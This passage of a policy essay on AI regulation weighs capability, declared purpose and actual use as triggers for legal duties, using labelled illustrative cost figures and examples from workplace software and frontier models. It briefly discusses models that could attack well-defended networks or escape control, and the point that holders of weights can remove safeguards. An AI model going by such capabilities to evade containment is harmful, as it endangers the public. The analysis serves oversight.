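| An American company pays for its users' copyright infringement | It encouraged the infringement, or its service has no substantial lawful use |
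| A German goes to prison over a hacking tool | The developer visibly made it for crime, and the accused is preparing one |

The pattern is not perfect, because the drug law can lead to prison even though its definition does not depend on the seller's wishes, and each court was interpreting a different text. But ability alone is not enough for punishment or damages in any of these cases. By the same reasoning, a government could fairly require an AI developer to test whether a model can write malicious software, but should not punish the developer for that ability alone.

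### What a duty may cost

A simple model shows why light duties need less evidence. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A duty is worthwhile if:

*p* × *H* × *r* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that someone will use the system harmfully, *H* is the harm that would follow, *r* is the share of that harm the duty prevents, and *c* is what the duty costs.

Suppose that harmful use of the meeting software would do €200,000 of damage, and that a duty would prevent half of it. A notice to staff and a short discussion might cost €1,000. The duty is worthwhile if the chance of harmful use is above:

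1,000 ÷ (200,000 × 0.5) = 1%

An independent audit for €30,000 would need a chance above 30%.

If a regulator knows only that the software can rate employees, it might put the chance of harmful use at a few per cent. That is high enough to justify the notice but far too low to justify the audit. The audit could make sense if the vendor advertises the software for appraisals, or if managers already use it that way, because harmful use would then be much more likely.

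The result changes when the potential harm is extreme. Suppose a model could contribute to a disaster costing €10 billion, and a €10 million security programme would prevent a tenth of that damage. The programme is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1%. Capability may then justify even a costly duty, without any evidence that somebody plans to cause a disaster. This is the best argument for basing the duties of the most advanced developers on what their models can do.

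The result also depends on what counts as harm. If the harm to employees is the pressure of being exposed to monitoring, it begins when the employer switches the software on, and *p* is close to 100%. A duty that costs €1,000 and removes half the pressure is then worthwhile if the pressure does more than €2,000 of harm. The German rule, which looks excessive if only actual misuse counts, looks much more reasonable under the courts' view of harm.

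The model cannot show which view is right. It also adds up costs and benefits that fall on different people, so a low-cost practice that badly harms a few employees could pass the test. Nobody knows *p* precisely, particularly for disasters that have never happened.

### Why a declared purpose loses its value as evidence

A vendor's description of its product is good evidence of intended use when no oversight duties depend on it, because an accurate description helps the vendor reach the right customers. If the description determines who has to pay for an audit, the vendor also has a reason to change it.

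Another invented example shows how much a regulator can learn from a vendor's description of its product. Of 100 vendors, 20 advertise their software for rating staff and 80 advertise it only for taking minutes. Customers use all 20 rating tools and four of the other products to rate staff. So 5% of the products advertised only for taking minutes are used to rate staff, compared with 24% of all the products on the market.

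Suppose a law then requires a €30,000 audit for software intended to rate staff. Of the 20 vendors that advertise this use, 15 delete the claim from their websites but keep the function. Now 95 vendors mention only meeting minutes, and customers of 19 of them use the software to rate staff. The chance that a vendor mentioning only minutes has such customers has risen from 5% to 20%, almost the same as for the market as a whole, although neither the software nor its use has changed. Vendors' descriptions have become nearly useless as evidence of how the software is used because the law relied on them.

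Some of the people Hacker and colleagues interviewed described companies changing how they present their products so that the products seem less exposed to the AI Act. The study does not report how many companies do this, and it links the practice to the lack of clear definitions and enforcement. Clearer rules could help, but vendors would also know exactly which words to avoid. Anderljung and Hazell make a similar point about restrictions on misuse, where very precise rules let people stay just within them.

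Some vendors will keep the claim because they would lose customers without it. Regulators can also look at evidence that is harder to change, such as what sales staff demonstrate, which functions customers pay extra for, and what customers ask the support team. Under American drug law, how a shop displays its scales can similarly count as evidence.

Companies can also design a product to stay below a capability threshold, as Nvidia did with its A800 chip, but doing so costs money and may make the product less dangerous. To avoid a trigger based on intended use, they may only have to delete a sentence from a website, which costs almost nothing and doesn't reduce the danger.

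### Three systems under each test

The tests give quite different results for three systems discussed earlier. The capability column shows the result under a rule aimed at the relevant risk, which is rating people in the first two cases and severe misuse or loss of control in the third.

| System | Capability | Intended purpose | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcriber that a firm uses only for minutes | Covered from its introduction | Not covered if the vendor sells it for minutes | Not covered until somebody uses the transcripts to rate staff |
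| General assistant that an employer uses to rank job applicants, against the provider's terms | Covered before anyone ranks an applicant | Provider probably not covered if it excludes this use clearly and consistently, but the employer may take on its duties | Employer covered from the first ranking |
| Frontier model (one of the most capable) that its developer uses only in its own lab | Covered once it reaches the threshold, unless the law also requires a release | Probably not covered, because it may have no declared purpose or no listed one | Covered only if the lab's work counts as a listed use |

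Capability is a sensible trigger for a notice and a discussion in the transcriber's case. But it would make no sense to require the vendor to prove that the software rates people accurately, because nobody wants it to rate anyone.

A general-purpose assistant that an employer uses to rank job applicants is the hardest case for a trigger based on intended purpose. Applicants face the same risk as they would with a dedicated recruitment tool, yet the provider has followed the European Commission's draft guidelines. A capability trigger would cover the assistant everywhere, including in a bakery that uses it to write birthday greetings. A trigger based on actual use would apply to the employer that ranks applicants, at the point when they should be told that software is ranking them. But that is too late for advance testing, so the employer should have to test the assistant before relying on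 its ranking.

A test based on purpose or listed uses could easily miss the danger of the frontier model. The lab may sincerely intend to use the model only to improve its own software, and writing code is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. If the model can also break into well-defended networks, the duty to contain it and protect its weights has to depend on that ability.

### What governments prohibit

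Governments have mostly prohibited uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, of which 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, whose entries in the study include advisory ethics principles.

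None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. A developer trying to comply with a ban on a dangerous ability would therefore have no threshold to test against, even though the main advantage of such a ban is that developers can test for compliance before release.

The preference for conduct fits the pattern in the court cases. A ban is the heaviest duty a government can impose, so legislators have good reason to limit bans to what people do. The study counted only bans, not duties to keep records or inform employees, so we can't conclude from it that lighter duties should also depend on use.

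One weakness of bans on use is that somebody has to notice the use. Only about half of the use prohibitions name any way of detecting a breach. Among all prohibitions that do name one, 14% identify a monitor other than the party that has to comply. If a government bans secret ratings of employees but relies on employers to report themselves, it will learn of few breaches.

The study excludes military and national security rules, which may contain more capability limits. The civilian rules it covers include one prohibition on helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on the ability to carry out cyberattacks, though these are the dangers for which waiting until somebody acts makes the least sense.

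### Combining the triggers in layers

Legislators can use capability to trigger light duties and add heavier ones when there is evidence of a harmful purpose or use. In the AI Act, the two triggers mostly apply independently, so an employer that buys a very capable assistant has no extra duty to find out what its managers do with it.

A layered rule for the workplace could begin when an employer introduces software that can rate people. The employer would list the software in a register open to its staff and log searches for information about individuals. If the vendor sells the software for rating people, or the employer plans to use it that way, someone would have to test its accuracy and check it for bias. Once a rating influences a decision, the employer would have to tell the person rated and have someone with authority review the decision.

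The log would make the later duties easier to enforce. Under a test based only on purpose, an employer can claim that it uses the software just to take meeting minutes. With a log, an inspector or the works council could see that managers searched for the least active employee shortly before every appraisal.

For the most capable models, the stricter duties would depend more on test results and on how the developer runs the model. Training compute could trigger a duty to notify the government and test the model. A dangerous test result would trigger stricter security requirements, and a developer could run the model without its usual safeguards only in an isolated environment.

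AI companies can also apply different safeguards to different users. Anderljung and Hazell suggest giving scientists who work on antidotes special approval to see toxic compounds that a drug discovery model filters out for everyone else. Companies could investigate users who repeatedly ask for suspicious material, or restrict their access. These measures work only while the company controls the model, because a user with a copy of the weights can remove the filters.

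One weakness of layered rules is that light duties add up when nearly all software includes AI. A duty that costs €1,000 per program is trivial for one program, but a firm with 200 programs would pay €200,000. One industrial company told Hacker and colleagues that it feared spending all its time on documentation. A single register for all of a firm's software would be cheaper than a separate file for each program, but employees might overlook the few entries that matter.

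Companies would still have a reason to avoid the more expensive layer. A vendor could accept the register but deny that its software is for rating people, so its declared purpose would be weaker evidence here too. The log reduces this problem only if someone outside management is allowed to read it and has the time. It also contains information about the managers who searched, and in Germany it would need the works council's agreement.

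Layers can repeat work that companies already do under other laws. The German bank N26 told Hacker and colleagues that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with its existing risk management rules. This is only one bank's estimate, and N26 would benefit from simpler rules. Still, legislators could let companies use the same documents for both sets of rules and add only what is missing.

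The information needed for the different layers is also spread across several companies. A provider may not know what its customers will do, and a customer may not know how the provider trained the model. An employee of the forklift maker Jungheinrich described this as a chicken-and-egg problem. If an employer has to test an assistant that ranks job applicants, the provider should have to give the employer enough technical information for the test, even if the provider's terms prohibit using the assistant that way.

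An authority also needs the power to move a system into a layer with heavier duties. Schwab and colleagues found eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, but only the European Union's AI Office can act on what it finds. If an institute can only publish reports, the developer's duties stay the same even when the institute finds that a model can attack well-defended networks.

Finally, adding duties step by step takes time. That delay is acceptable for a tool that rates employees, because an employer can correct an appraisal and switch the software off. But nobody can recall published weights, so if a model may be able to help cause a disaster, the heavy duties have to apply before publication, even if the developer only wants to share its research.
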